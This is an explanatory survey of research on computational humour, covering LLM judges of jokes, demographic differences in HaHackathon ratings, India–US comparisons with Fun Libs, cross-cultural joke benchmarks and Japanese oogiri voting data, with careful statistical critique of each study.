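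These errors matter more when a judge also selects training material. For *HumorGen*, Llama ranked 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts, and Ajayi and Mitra trained a small model on the ten it ranked highest for each prompt. Llama also judged the results on their new prompts, and ranked the small model third of 15, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Qwen produced a similar ranking, which is some reassurance, although a smaller model from the same Qwen 2.5 series had written nearly half of the training jokes.

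Further training on 998 jokes by the stand-up comedian Shaun Eli lowered the small model's rating from 1084 to 653. Ajayi and Mitra conclude that jokes meant for the stage make poor training material for written humour. They may be right, but the rating came from automated comparisons, and an audience that enjoys stand-up might have preferred the retrained model.

### Blind comparisons with human jokes

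People's opinions of AI humour may change when they know who wrote it, so a fair comparison hides the author. In *The Roast of GPT4o*, another paper in the 2026 workshop proceedings, Lemmens, Genette and colleagues did this with celebrity roasts, in which comedians insult a famous guest. Participants gave about equal ratings to excerpts from human roasts, collected from the American channel Comedy Central, and from roasts by GPT-4o. In a second round, they did poorly at telling which were human, although GPT-4o kept reusing certain phrases. Automatic detectors also did poorly.

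IberLEF (2026), a series of contests for Spanish, also set programs the task of telling generated jokes from human ones.

The roast result applies only to text, because written excerpts leave out the comedian's timing and the guest's reactions. The lack of a significant difference also does not prove that the two kinds of insult were equally funny, especially in a study that its researchers call exploratory.

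Selection can also bias comparisons between human and model jokes. Tikhonov and Ivanov point out that human jokes have often been filtered beforehand. Comedians drop the lines that fail and readers share the jokes they like, while a model's jokes usually go into the test unfiltered. Generating 50 jokes and keeping one applies a similar filter if the choice reflects what people enjoy.

The group whose jokes are funniest on average can differ from the group that writes the best individual jokes. eWeek's *Who is Funnier, Humans or AI?* describes a study in which people working alone, GPT-4, and people working with AI wrote captions for popular meme pictures about work, food and sports. GPT-4's memes were the funniest on average, but people working alone made the funniest individual memes. People who worked with AI produced many more ideas, but their memes were no better on average.

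## HaHackathon: how ratings differ by gender and age in the United States

The organisers of HaHackathon, an earlier SemEval contest, recorded raters' ages and genders, so its ratings can be used to check whether men and women, or younger and older people, prefer different jokes. MWAHAHA's ranking cannot show this because it combined the votes of anonymous visitors and paid raters. In *SemEval-2021 Task 7*, Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2021) had Americans rate 10,000 short English texts for humour and offence.

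### The texts and the questions

Of the 10,000 texts, 8,000 were tweets, some from humorous accounts and others from celebrities, trivia accounts and charities. The other 2,000 were jokes from Reddit that mention a common target of hate speech, such as women, gay people or a religious minority. The group is the butt of half of these jokes and is only mentioned in the rest. The organisers included both kinds so that a program could not learn to call a joke offensive just because it contains a word like "fat".

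The 1,821 raters were US citizens and native English speakers, recruited through Prolific. They rated an average of 111 texts each. Each text went to five people in each of four age groups: 18–25, 26–40, 41–55 and 56–70.

Raters first said whether a text was meant to be humorous. If they said yes, they rated its funniness from 1 to 5 or chose "I don't get it". They also said whether the text was generally offensive and whether it was personally offensive. A text was generally offensive if it attacked people simply for belonging to a group or was likely to offend many people. It was personally offensive if it hurt the rater, or if the rater felt hurt on someone else's behalf. Raters who answered yes to either question scored the offence from 1 to 5.

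Raters agreed most about whether a text was meant as a joke (Krippendorff's alpha 0.74), less about general offence (0.52) and least about funniness (0.12). The organisers had hoped to raise agreement by taking texts and raters from the same country, but on funniness the raters agreed slightly less than the Spanish crowd of Castro and colleagues (0.16).

### Predicting which texts divide people

The best of 58 teams predicted with 98.2% accuracy whether most raters would call a text a joke. Some of the remaining errors are debatable. One text is a riddle about what you call a gay man in a wheelchair, with the answer "A human being". All ten leading systems classified it as humorous, as did nearly half of the raters, but the majority label was "not humorous".

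In predicting a joke's mean funniness, the best system had a typical error of 0.50 points on a scale from 0 to 5. It would have been much less accurate for individual raters. The variance of a joke's ratings, which is their average squared distance from the mean, had a median of 1.79. For a typical joke, a prediction half a point away from the mean would therefore miss one rater's score by about 1.4 points:

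√(1.79 + 0.50²) ≈ 1.4

The organisers also asked teams to predict which jokes people would disagree about. They called a joke controversial if the variance of its funniness ratings was above 1.79. Thirty-six teams tried this task, and the winner was right only 49.4% of the time.

The winner had the highest F1 score, which combines recall (the share of controversial jokes that a system finds) with precision (the share of its "controversial" labels that are correct):

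F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Five teams had identical results, with an accuracy of 45.4% and an F1 of 0.624. A system would get exactly these scores by labelling every joke controversial if 45.4% of them were. The winner's F1 was only slightly higher, at 0.630. Labelling no joke controversial would have given an accuracy of 54.6%, higher than the winner's, but an F1 of zero.

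The third-place team labelled a joke controversial if its predicted funniness was at least 3. The organisers calculated that the best such threshold would be right 58% of the time, even if applied to the actual mean ratings.

Noisy labels are part of the difficulty. Many jokes must have been close to the cut-off, and 20 ratings give only a rough estimate of how much people disagree, so another 20 raters would have changed many of the labels. The organisers also counted "I don't get it" as a funniness rating of 0, so a joke that most people enjoyed but a few did not understand could look controversial.

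The teams also had no information about the raters, because the organisers did not release the raters' ages and genders for the contest. All the leading systems used language models from 2021 or earlier. Newer models might do better, but they could not predict the part of the label that comes from chance.

### What a difference of 53% against 50% means

In *Don't Take it Personally* (2022), Meaney, Wilson and colleagues analysed the individual ratings by gender and age. They excluded texts that raters had labelled as not humorous and texts with fewer than three funniness ratings, leaving 121,622 ratings of 6,918 texts.

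To compare men and women, the researchers took each group's average ratings of the texts, paired men's averages with women's, and calculated how often the men's average was higher. If the groups did not differ, the result would be 50%.

| Rating | Pairs in which the men's average was higher |
|---|---|
| Funniness | 53.3% |
| General offence | 47.0% |
| Personal offence | 41.5% |

Someone who always bet that the men's average funniness rating was higher would win about 53 bets in 100. If the averages follow a bell curve, this corresponds to a gap of about 0.12 standard deviations, and gender accounts for about 0.4% of the variation in the averages. The difference is statistically significant because there were thousands of texts. The check on card players would probably have missed a gap this small, because its margins of error were several points wide.

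The gap in personal offence is larger, at about 0.3 standard deviations by the same calculation. Its exact size is uncertain because many texts offended nobody, and Meaney and colleagues do not explain how they counted ties.

A small average difference can still hide large differences on particular texts. Meaney and colleagues looked at 40 texts on which men's and women's average ratings for general offence differed by at least 1.5 points. They give four examples, paraphrased here:

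| Joke | Funniness: women | Funniness: men | General offence: women | General offence: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sexual joke mocking the bodies of Japanese women | 1.0 | 2.2 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| Someone who "helps blind kids" explains that "blind" is a verb | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Two condoms outside a gay bar, with a crude pun on getting drunk | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| A Jewish pirate learns of his wife's death, with a pun on "shiva" | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.1 |

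The first joke's mean rating over all raters would be about 1.5, even though every woman gave it the lowest possible score and the men rated it about average. The joke about the gay bar shows the opposite pattern, with men more offended and less amused. Across the 40 texts, women tended to be more offended by jokes about gay and transgender people, and men by jokes about religion. The texts that women found more offensive than men did also more often contained violence or racial slurs.

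Men and women probably differ less on these four jokes than the averages suggest, because Meaney and colleagues chose the jokes for their large gaps. Each average comes from only about ten people. The ratings vary so much that a 1.2-point gap in funniness, as on the first joke, would arise by chance on about one text in twenty, or more than 300 of the 6,918. The 2.9-point gap in offence on the same joke is much harder to explain by chance.

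The choice of jokes may also have affected the overall difference. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) reports a search of the HaHackathon texts for jokes that belittle a single group. GPT-4.1 made a first selection, which people checked, keeping 737 jokes. Women were the target of 72 of these and men of 21. A collection with more jokes about men might have narrowed the gap in funniness ratings or even reversed it.

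### When offence makes a joke less funny

Across all raters, funniness had a rank correlation of −0.13 with general offence and −0.19 with personal offence. People tended to find offensive jokes less funny, but the link was weak.

Women gave lower funniness ratings to jokes they found offensive, whether the offence was general or personal. Men gave lower ratings to jokes that offended them personally, but general offence had almost no link with how funny they found a joke. A man might therefore recognise that a joke attacks a group and find it just as funny, as long as it does not hurt him or anyone he cares about.

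Men gave fewer high offence ratings than women, which could by itself weaken a correlation. But men gave especially few high ratings for personal offence, and the correlation was still visible there, so the difference between the two kinds of offence is probably real. People who dislike a joke may also be quicker to call it offensive, so it is less clear which reaction comes first.

The link also depends on the texts. In the contest paper, Meaney and colleagues found a correlation of −0.42 between the average funniness and offence ratings of the Reddit jokes, but almost none (−0.03) for the tweets. More than 60% of the tweets had an average offence rating of 0.1 or less, so they contained little to offend anyone.

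The link between offence and lower funniness also varied with age. It was weakest among raters aged 18 to 25 and grew stronger in each older group. Raters over 40 also gave higher offence ratings, and those aged 56 to 70 were the most likely to give a 5 for general offence. Meaney and colleagues point out that this contradicts the popular idea that people born after 1995 are unusually easy to offend. The increase with age seemed stronger among women than among men, but each text had only 20 ratings, so each combination of age and gender had only two or three per text.

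The statistical tests make the age differences look more certain than they are. Some of them treat every rating as independent, although each person gave about 111. Each age group had only about 450 people, so a few very easily offended raters could have noticeably affected the results. The ratings also come from a single period, so they cannot show whether people become more sensitive as they age or whether these generations always differed.

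A dataset that uses a live audience's laughter as the correct answer may treat the ratings of people who are offended as errors. In *So You Think You're Funny?*, Mittal, Jeevan and colleagues (2021) scored clips of stand-up comedy by how long the audience laughed. To check these scores, they asked three raters to judge only the laughter. The one woman gave some clips lower scores than the two men did, and Mittal and colleagues suspect that she was reacting to the content, including insensitivity towards women. The scores based on laughter were closer to the men's. One woman's ratings are little evidence about women in general, but a model trained on the laughter would learn to treat these clips as funny.

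### Knowledge or candour

Men and women were about equally good at recognising jokes. On the Reddit jokes, 3.8% of men's answers and 3.7% of women's were "not humorous". Women chose "I don't get it" more often, in 7.4% of their ratings compared with 5.8% of men's. This gap was smaller on the tweets.

Across all the texts, raters aged 56 to 70 chose "I don't get it" most often. Those aged 26 to 40 chose it least often and gave the highest funniness ratings. The age difference in understanding is less certain than the gender difference, because a separate test comparing the age groups joke by joke fell just short of statistical significance.

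One explanation is that some raters lacked the knowledge a joke required. Another is that some people admit confusion more readily than others. Meaney and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Nancy Bell in which people were given jokes designed to make no sense. Women tended to say openly that they didn't understand, while men tended to show it indirectly by asking questions. Raters couldn't ask questions on the HaHackathon website, so a man reluctant to admit confusion might have given the joke a low rating instead.

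Asking raters to explain each joke would distinguish these possibilities. If men and women explained equally many jokes correctly, the gap would come from candour. Candour also affects the funniness scores, because a rater who admits to not understanding a joke contributes a 0 to its mean in the contest data, while one who hides it might contribute a 2. If the comparison of men's and women's averages also used zeros, some of the 53.3% may come from candour instead of taste.

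### Psychological research on gender and age

Psychologists have studied gender differences in humour for decades, but *Is an Ideal Sense of Humor Gendered?*, a cross-national study, concludes that the literature "eludes easy generalization". Men often prefer sexual or aggressive jokes, but some studies have found that both men and women prefer jokes at the other gender's expense. Critics object to the use of ready-made jokes in this research, because most humour in daily life arises in conversation. The same objection applies to HaHackathon, because raters saw the texts without a teller or a situation.

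Men and women differ most consistently over jokes that attack people. *Loving and sharing dark humour* (Brigaud, Guilbert and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review which found that men and women mostly enjoy the same forms of humour, but that women enjoy sexual and hostile humour less, especially hostile jokes aimed at women. HaHackathon has many sexual and hostile jokes, so its gender gap may be wider than that for ordinary humour.

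According to *Joking apart* (2024), a team led by Robin Dunbar of the University of Oxford found that men rated visual jokes in cartoons more highly, while women preferred political commentary and jokes about close relationships. The participants were 1,740 women and 1,640 men visiting an exhibition at the Cartoon Museum in London. CTV News reports that they chose the funnier cartoon in each of 18 pairs. A habit of giving high scores cannot affect a choice between two cartoons, so these results are better evidence than HaHackathon's ratings that men's and women's tastes differ. However, they cannot show whether men or women are more amused overall.

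Brigaud and colleagues found no significant difference between men's and women's ratings of dark jokes. They asked 174 French adults, half of them women, to rate how funny 12 jokes about death, disease and suffering were on a scale from 1 to 4. In one joke, a child no longer wants to sleep next to Grandma, and the parents reply that they can't afford to bury her. Men gave an average of 2.79 and women 2.60. With so few people, the margin of error is about a quarter of a point, so the study cannot rule out a difference as small as HaHackathon's.

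People's "need for humour", or how much they like making and seeking out jokes, predicted their ratings better. The half with the higher need gave an average rating of 2.95, compared with 2.43 for the other half. Women did find joking about such topics less acceptable than men did (2.50 against 3.04). Brigaud and colleagues suggest that social expectations influence what women say about the topic in general, but have less effect when women read an actual joke. In HaHackathon, by contrast, women's judgements of general offence were associated with lower funniness ratings.

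Earlier findings on dark humour conflict, and researchers report some of them differently. Brigaud and colleagues write that women in an Italian survey found jokes about Covid-19 more aversive but funnier than men did. Meaney and colleagues say the same survey showed that women found the jokes more aversive and less funny.

The evidence on age is also contradictory. *Keep joking* (Hevin, Gounden and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 101 French adults about six forms of humour, including puns, satire and slapstick. Younger adults reported enjoying humour more than older adults did, but the order of preference was much the same at every age, and dark humour always scored low. Some earlier studies that used actual jokes or cartoons found that older people understood them less well but enjoyed them more. The survey measured how people see themselves, and Hevin and colleagues note that older adults may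 have absorbed the stereotype that old people lack humour.

### How little a group average says about a person

Knowing someone's gender or age may not help much in predicting what will amuse them. *The Relative Importance of Joke and Audience Characteristics in Eliciting Amusement* reports five studies, each with between 118 and 54,905 participants. It divides the variation in funniness ratings into three parts: how funny a joke is on average, how easily a person is amused on average, and how well a particular joke suits a particular person. The fit between person and joke accounted for the most variation, followed by differences between people and then differences between jokes. If each person rated each joke only once, some of this apparent fit would be due to chance.

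HaHackathon supports the same caution, because raters of the same gender or age group agreed about funniness roughly as little as raters in general. One woman may hate the joke about blind children and love the one about the gay bar, while another feels the opposite.

*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports that giving a language model more demographic attributes about a person can reduce its agreement with people. Its tasks included judging toxicity, politeness and offensiveness, so the result may not carry over to humour.

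The HaHackathon analysis also covers only gender and age. Most of the raters were white and politically liberal, and Meaney and colleagues did not compare ethnic or religious groups. They therefore cannot say whether Jewish and Christian raters took the joke about the pirate differently, or whether the joke about Japanese women offended Asian American women more than it offended white women. When a joke targets a particular group, belonging to that group could easily matter more than gender or age. The comparison of men and women leaves out the four raters who declined to give their gender.

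Everyone who rated the texts was in the United States. Readers elsewhere may not know the celebrities and stereotypes that the jokes rely on, and they may disagree with the raters about which jokes are harmless and which are insulting.

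## Fun Libs: the same stories judged in India and the United States

In *Judge me by my size (noun), do you?* (2020), Garimella, Banea and colleagues had people in India and the United States rate the same funny stories. They also built YodaLib, a program designed to write such stories for one country at a time. YodaLib is now mainly of historical interest because it relies on BERT, a Google language model from 2018. But researchers can still use the ratings to compare the two countries, which they can't do with HaHackathon's ratings.

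### The game and its judges

In the party game Mad Libs, players supply words of a given kind, such as a noun or a body part, without seeing the story they will go into. Garimella and colleagues used Fun Libs, a set of 50 similar stories that other researchers had prepared for experiments. They replaced four that suited an American audience, about Kim Kardashian, baseball, the Boston Tea Party and the Statue of Liberty. The remaining subjects included cats, snoring, Facebook and Batman, so judges in both countries were likely to understand the references.

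The players could see the stories and chose words to make them funny, without slang or sexual references. One American player turned Batman into a "bland" superhero who, as a child, saw a robber "kiss" his parents. Three players from each country filled in each story, and five judges from the same country graded the result from 0 (not funny) to 3 (funny). For the ten stories reserved for testing, judges from the other country also graded the results.

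All the participants were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. To qualify as a judge, a candidate had to give a 0 to three unaltered Wikipedia texts and at least a 1 to three of four stories that people had filled in to be funny. Candidates also had to answer questions about the stories and spend at least four minutes on the task. Fifty of the 60 American candidates passed, but only 43 of the 100 Indian candidates did. Garimella and colleagues say this screening ensured unbiased judges. It also excluded anyone who did not find this sort of wordplay funny, which probably made the two audiences more alike than the two groups of candidates were.

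### Training one program for each country

YodaLib has two parts that differ by country. The first is a version of BERT, a model trained on English Wikipedia and a collection of books to predict a missing word from the words around it. Garimella and colleagues trained one copy further on 35,000 blog posts from India and another on 33,000 from the United States, so that each would suggest words a writer from that country might use.

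The second part is a humour classifier. It takes a sentence with and without its blanks filled and estimates how likely the filled version is to be funny. A sentence counted as funny if at least half of its added words were funny to most of the judges.

For each blank in a story, YodaLib takes the 10,000 most likely words, removes those of the wrong kind, and uses the classifier to rank the resulting sentences. It keeps the best 100 and moves to the next blank. The list has to be long enough to include less likely words, because "cats prepare milk" might amuse someone, while the more likely "cats drink milk" is dull. Finally, the program joins sentences that are funny and similar in meaning to the ones before them.

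The classifier was right 84.4% of the time for India and 88.6% for the United States; guessing would score 50% on either. Because players had been trying to be funny, they produced few unfunny sentences to learn from, so Garimella and colleagues added Wikipedia sentences in which BERT had replaced a word with a likely one. The reported scores imply that these made up 72% of the unfunny examples in the Indian validation set and 85% in the American one. A classifier could do well by telling Wikipedia sentences from the players' sentences, which makes the accuracy figures weaker evidence that it can recognise humour. The larger share of Wikipedia sentences in the American set may also explain part of its higher accuracy.

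Garimella and colleagues instead attribute the lead partly to BERT's original training text, which they believe favoured American English. They cite a second test that used the Wikipedia sentences without replacing any words. Accuracy fell to 80.1% for India but hardly changed for the United States, at 89.1%. Adding words from Indian blogs therefore seems to have helped the Indian classifier, though the drop was only 15 of 346 sentences. The researchers also suspect that Indian players wrote weaker stories because fewer of them knew the game.

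### Which stories each country preferred

The table gives the average grades for the ten test stories, on the scale from 0 to 3.

| Who or what filled the blanks | Indian judges | American judges |
|---|---|---|
| Indian players | 1.17 | 1.39 |
| American players | 1.57 | 1.41 |
| BERT without the added training | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| YodaLib, Indian version | 1.60 | 1.32 |
| YodaLib, American version | 1.70 | 1.48 |

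Indian judges clearly preferred the American players' stories to the Indian players' stories, while American judges liked both about equally. Garimella and colleagues conclude that judges generally enjoy humour from the other country more than humour from their own, but this holds only for the Indian judges. Stories from each country did, however, get higher grades from the other country's judges than from its own.

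If people prefer humour from their own country, they should grade stories from home higher on average than foreign ones. Averaging over both countries cancels out differences in how generous the judges were and how well the players wrote. The players' stories averaged 1.29 with judges from their own country and 1.48 with foreign judges. For YodaLib's stories, the averages were 1.54 and 1.51. Training a version for each country gave YodaLib a home advantage of just 0.03 points, and Indian judges graded its American version at least as high, on average, as its Indian one.

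The paper's claim that YodaLib is funnier than human players relies mostly on the three stories out of each ten that the judges themselves had graded highest, while the players' stories were not selected this way. Over all ten, Indian judges still graded YodaLib above the players, but American judges graded the Indian version slightly below the Indian players.

Garimella and colleagues compared how the chosen words fitted the stories, rather than compiling a list of each country's favourite words. Judges also rated whether each story was coherent and how far it strayed from its title. The table shows how these ratings correlated with funniness for stories by American players.

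| | Indian judges | American judges |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Straying from the title | 0.62 | −0.59 |

American judges liked these stories better when they made sense and kept to the subject, as the one about a bland Batman did, while Indian judges liked them better when they strayed from it. A difference this large is unlikely to be chance, even with only 30 stories, and it is the study's best evidence of a difference in taste. But the judges in each country rated coherence and straying separately, so the two groups may have understood the questions differently. The contrast was also much weaker for the stories that YodaLib wrote.

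Judges within each country disagreed a great deal, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21 in India and 0.17 in the United States. An Indian judge's rating of a story may be closer to an American's than to another Indian's. The 43 Indian judges did paid online work in English, so their average rating is weak evidence of what other people in India find funny.

### LaughLab and the funniest nation

A much larger comparison of countries took place almost twenty years earlier. In September 2001, psychologist Richard Wiseman and the British Association for the Advancement of Science opened LaughLab, a website for finding the world's funniest joke. Visitors could submit jokes or rate a random selection after giving their age, gender and nationality. According to Penguin's page for the project's book, *Laughlab*, the project drew 40,000 jokes and 350,000 raters.

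The winner is about two hunters, one of whom collapses. The other phones the emergency services and says his friend is dead. The operator tells him to make sure first. The operator hears a shot, and then the hunter asks what to do next.

DW's *Laughter in the Lab* (2002) reports that people in Britain, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand preferred wordplay, while Americans and Canadians preferred jokes that made someone look stupid. Other Europeans liked surreal jokes and jokes about illness, death and marriage. Germans gave the highest ratings overall. The Irish Times' *Scientists isolate funniest joke (no joking)* adds that Germans had no particular preference, which might explain their high ratings.

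These averages cover only people who chose to visit a joke website in 2001. Radiolab's *A Joke's a Joke the World Around?* (2010) calls the results "extremely skewed" for this reason, and the skew probably differs by country. Chortle's *World's best joke revealed* (2002) notes that all the jokes were in English. Germans willing to rate jokes in a foreign language may have been unusually keen on jokes, while British visitors may simply have heard about the site on the news. Germans may also have used the rating scale more generously, as some of Jester's users did.

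Each joke also received few ratings. Radiolab gives a total of 1.5 million, an average of about 37 per joke, and they came from about 70 countries. That is enough to compare broad types of joke in the countries with the most visitors, but not to tell how Belgians, for example, rated a particular joke.

A joke can also win such a contest without being anyone's favourite. Hensher, in *Have you heard the one about the scientist and the jokes?*, called it a fallacy to think the most universally popular joke could be the funniest. In Hensher's view, jokes on taboo subjects are funnier to people who can imagine others being appalled. The people appalled by such a joke will give it low ratings, which will lower its average.

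Later rankings of nations are mostly based on people's answers about themselves. Chortle's *Sorry, Britain's NOT the funniest country* (2025) reports on one that covered 30 countries and put the Czech Republic first, Britain 18th, the United States 29th and the Philippines last. Jokepit's *Sorry, Britain's NOT the funniest country* gives the sample as just over 6,000 people, or about 200 per country. They answered the Humour Styles Questionnaire rather than rating jokes. The questionnaire covers how people use humour, for instance to bond with others or to put themselves down.

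The differences at the top were tiny. Time Out's *A study just named this European nation the world's funniest country* (2025), which attributes the ranking to the money-transfer company Remitly, lists the Czech Republic at 72.33 out of 100, Portugal at 71.42 and Ireland at 71.18. If individual scores typically varied by 10 points, the margin of error for each country would be about 1.4 points, more than the gap between first and third place. The ranking also adds up different styles of humour, which is an odd way to measure funniness because a nation can rise by being sarcastic or self-defeating.

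In a survey of six European countries by the pollster YouGov, 91% of Danes, 90% of Swedes, 89% of Britons and 87% of Germans said they had a good sense of humour. The two-point difference between Britons' and Germans' self-ratings would barely help a model predict how people in either country would receive a joke.

### Missing the reference

The Fun Libs judges knew what the stories were about, but jokes from another country often depend on things an outsider has never heard of. A model without this background knowledge has no basis for judging how funny the jokes are. Most recent tests of models on humour outside American English test for it.

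*Chumor 2.0* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) collected jokes from Ruo Zhi Ba, a Chinese forum known for absurd logic and wordplay. In one, Xiaoming gets hair extensions during the first lunar month and his uncle comes back to life. The joke reverses a folk belief that getting a haircut in that month will kill your uncle, so it makes no sense to readers who don't know the belief.

GPT-4o and ERNIE 4 Turbo, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote explanations of the jokes. Five native speakers then decided by majority vote whether each of more than 3,300 explanations fully explained its joke. Ten models made the same decision, and the best two scored 60.3%. Three native speakers who were new to the project averaged 78.3% on a sample of 200.

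About 56% of the explanations were inadequate, so rejecting all of them would have scored 56%, more than most of the models managed. The models usually erred by accepting bad explanations. GPT-4o accepted 80% of them, and ERNIE accepted 97% when told to reason step by step. This may have more to do with lenient judging than with a lack of knowledge about China, since the models scored only 60% to 70% even on situational jokes, which need little cultural knowledge. On jokes that need such knowledge, they scored 42% to 63%.

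The models in this test date from 2024, and stronger ones may do much better. Specialised training can also help. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* mentions CFunModel, which was trained on several Chinese humour collections and recognises humour better than general-purpose models.

*MemeCULT-1K* (Dipto, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether a missing reference is the problem by supplying it. The study used 1,000 South Asian memes, about a third each in Bengali, Hindi and English. Thirteen models explained every meme twice, first on its own and then with a short note on the cultural background. Three people scored some of the explanations from 1 to 5. The table shows the average scores without and with the note.

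| | English | Bengali | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.90 → 4.10 | 3.75 → 4.25 | 4.00 → 4.20 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3.60 → 4.20 | 3.25 → 4.00 | 3.40 → 3.80 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3.45 → 4.05 | 2.40 → 3.78 | 3.67 → 3.82 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.15 → 3.00 | 1.63 → 2.63 | 1.80 → 2.25 |

The note helped every model in every language. GPT-5 Nano gained most on the Bengali memes, where its score had been lowest, evidently because it had lacked the background. Gemini 2.5 Flash had little to gain, and without the note it did about as well in Hindi as in English. For the better models, then, a meme's language may matter less than whether the model recognises the film, cricketer or saying behind it.

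Some of the improvement may come from models repeating the notes. The same team of annotators wrote both the notes and the reference explanations. With the notes, some very small models matched the reference explanations more closely than Gemini 2.5 Pro did on an automatic similarity measure, though they are unlikely to have understood the memes better.

Dipto and colleagues sorted the mistakes of two models by cause and checked which ones the note corrected. Of the errors they attributed to missing cultural knowledge, the note fixed 13% to 33% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 9% to 22% for Gemma, depending on the language. Either the notes were too short to fix the rest, or the models could not use the facts in them to identify what was funny. Dipto and colleagues write that the notes helped least with errors involving wordplay and sound. That is true for Gemma, but Gemini corrected more of these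 than of its knowledge errors in both English and Bengali.

Explanations seem to help translators in a similar way. The survey of subjective language describes an experiment on translating jokes from English into Thai. Prompts that included explanations preserved the most jokes, particularly those with idioms and cultural references, though Thai readers may still not find the translated jokes funny.

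Good results at recognising foreign jokes are weaker evidence of cultural knowledge. In *A Cross-Cultural Analysis of Humor Detection and Interpretation in Large Language Models*, Epprecht (2025) tested models on German jokes, among others, and found that the models identified them unexpectedly well. Epprecht suspected that the models were recognising the jokes by their layout, and so added ordinary dialogue of similar length and punctuation, and versions of the jokes with the humour removed.

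### Knowing the reference and disagreeing about the joke

A model can recognise every reference in a joke and still wrongly predict how an audience will react. According to the benign violation theory, people have to see a joke as harmless to find it funny, and what counts as harmless varies between countries. *Harm or Humor* (Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues, 2026) tested the harmlessness condition with 2,000 English and 1,000 Arabic jokes. Seven volunteers labelled each joke as safe or harmful, taking into account the culture it was meant for.

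One Arabic joke is a riddle about what a clever Sa'idi (a person from Upper Egypt) has in common with Superman. The answer is that both are fictional. The volunteers marked it as implicitly harmful, because it contains no rude words and a reader has to know that Egyptians tell jokes about Sa'idis being stupid to see the harm.

GPT-5.2's labels matched the volunteers' on 90.3% of the English jokes and 83.4% of the Arabic ones. The gap was widest for implicit harm, where the model identified 87.9% of the harmful jokes in English but 71.9% in Arabic. The labels don't show whether it failed to recognise the stereotypes or recognised them but rated the jokes as mild. The collections also differ in more than language, since the English jokes are mostly puns and the Arabic ones come in several dialects.

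ALLaM, a model trained specifically for Arabic, did not solve the problem. It caught 92% of the implicitly harmful Arabic jokes, but its overall accuracy was only 55.8%. These figures imply that it also labelled about three-quarters of the safe jokes harmful. A model that makes this error so often would be a poor guide to what Arabic speakers laugh at. Puns can cause the opposite error. Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *PunMemeCN* that the punchline of a Chinese meme can hide harmful content from automatic detection.

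Even these labels record what seven people considered harmful, not what they found funny. One joke labelled explicitly harmful is about a student who takes Viagra because his professor told him to study hard, and plenty of people would laugh at it. To separate knowledge from taste, researchers would have to check that both the model and the raters understood a joke, then ask raters in several countries how funny it was. Fun Libs came close to this by choosing familiar subjects, but it covered only two countries and ten test stories.

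Some recent work adapts humour to broad cultural regions rather than to individual countries. In *Culture-Aware Humorous Captioning*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write funny captions for either an "Eastern" or a "Western" context. It learned first from 3,000 Western captions and then from a smaller number of Eastern ones. Other models wrote these captions, and people spot-checked them. During training, an LLM judge ranked the model's attempts. The largest gains were in how well the captions fitted the requested context. But "Eastern" covers several billion people, and the captions were fitted to a language model's idea of what those people find funny. Garimella and colleagues instead asked 43 Indians, who preferred the American version.

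## Oogiri: groups of Japanese voters with different tastes

Judges from the same country disagreed a great deal about the Fun Libs stories, so a national average may describe few people well. Votes on oogiri, a Japanese comedy game, let researchers look for groups with different tastes within one country.

In oogiri, players give funny answers to a prompt, on television or online. One prompt is "We are recruiting heroes. What are the eligibility requirements?", and one answer is "Someone whose hometown was destroyed." This is an absurd requirement for a job, but in many adventure stories the hero sets out after losing their home.

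### Votes from oogiri websites

Several websites run oogiri contests in which users write answers and vote for the funniest. On Bokete, voters can see how many votes each answer already has, which may influence their choice, and early answers have more time to collect votes. Two other sites, Oogiri-Chaya and Oogiri Sogo, hide the counts until voting ends. Part of Oogiri-GO, a multilingual dataset introduced in *Let's Think Outside the Box* (2023), comes from Bokete.

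*Oogiri-Master* (Murakami, Kamigaito and colleagues, 2025) collected 908 prompts and 82,536 answers from Oogiri Sogo. Each voter has three votes per prompt. An average prompt has 96 answers and 172 votes, and the winning answer gets about ten votes.

For each prompt, the team compared the three answers with the most votes with three that got none. The popular answers were slightly shorter (14 characters compared with 16). GPT-5 scored a sample of both groups on eight qualities, and the groups differed most in how much an answer changed the reader's view of the prompt.

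The team also built a test of 600 questions, most of which ask for the funniest of two to four answers. Claude Opus 4 averaged 68.7% and GPT-5 67.6%, compared with about 42% for guessing. The majority answer of 21 paid crowd workers also scored 68.7%. But on questions that asked whether a single answer was funny, the workers' majority agreed with the site's votes 54.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

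Murakami and colleagues suspect that the workers differed from the site's users in age and interests. The scoring may also be at fault, because it treats answers without votes as unfunny. Someone with three votes for 96 answers has to pass over most of the answers, including some they may have enjoyed.

### Relatable answers and novel answers

In *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied which qualities of an answer affect how people and models judge it. They took 200 prompts from Bokete and Oogiri-Chaya, half text and half images, and gathered eight answers to each. Four native Japanese speakers rated every answer from 0 to 4 for novelty, clarity, relevance, intelligence, empathy and overall funniness. "Empathy" here means how easily a reader can understand the situation and feelings in an answer.

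Three language models then rated the same answers on the same scales. The table shows the average ratings by people and by one of the models, GPT-4.1.

| Answer | Relatability, people | Funniness, people | Funniness, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, most votes | 2.62 | 2.56 | 2.64 |
| Human, average votes | 2.10 | 1.91 | 2.60 |
| Human, fewest votes | 1.51 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.05 | 1.80 | 2.95 |
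| Written by GPT-4.1 | 1.86 | 1.62 | 2.90 |
| Written by Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.83 | 1.50 | 2.79 |
| Serious answer by GPT-4.1 | 2.02 | 0.98 | 1.40 |
| Winning answer to a different prompt | 0.73 | 0.68 | 2.41 |

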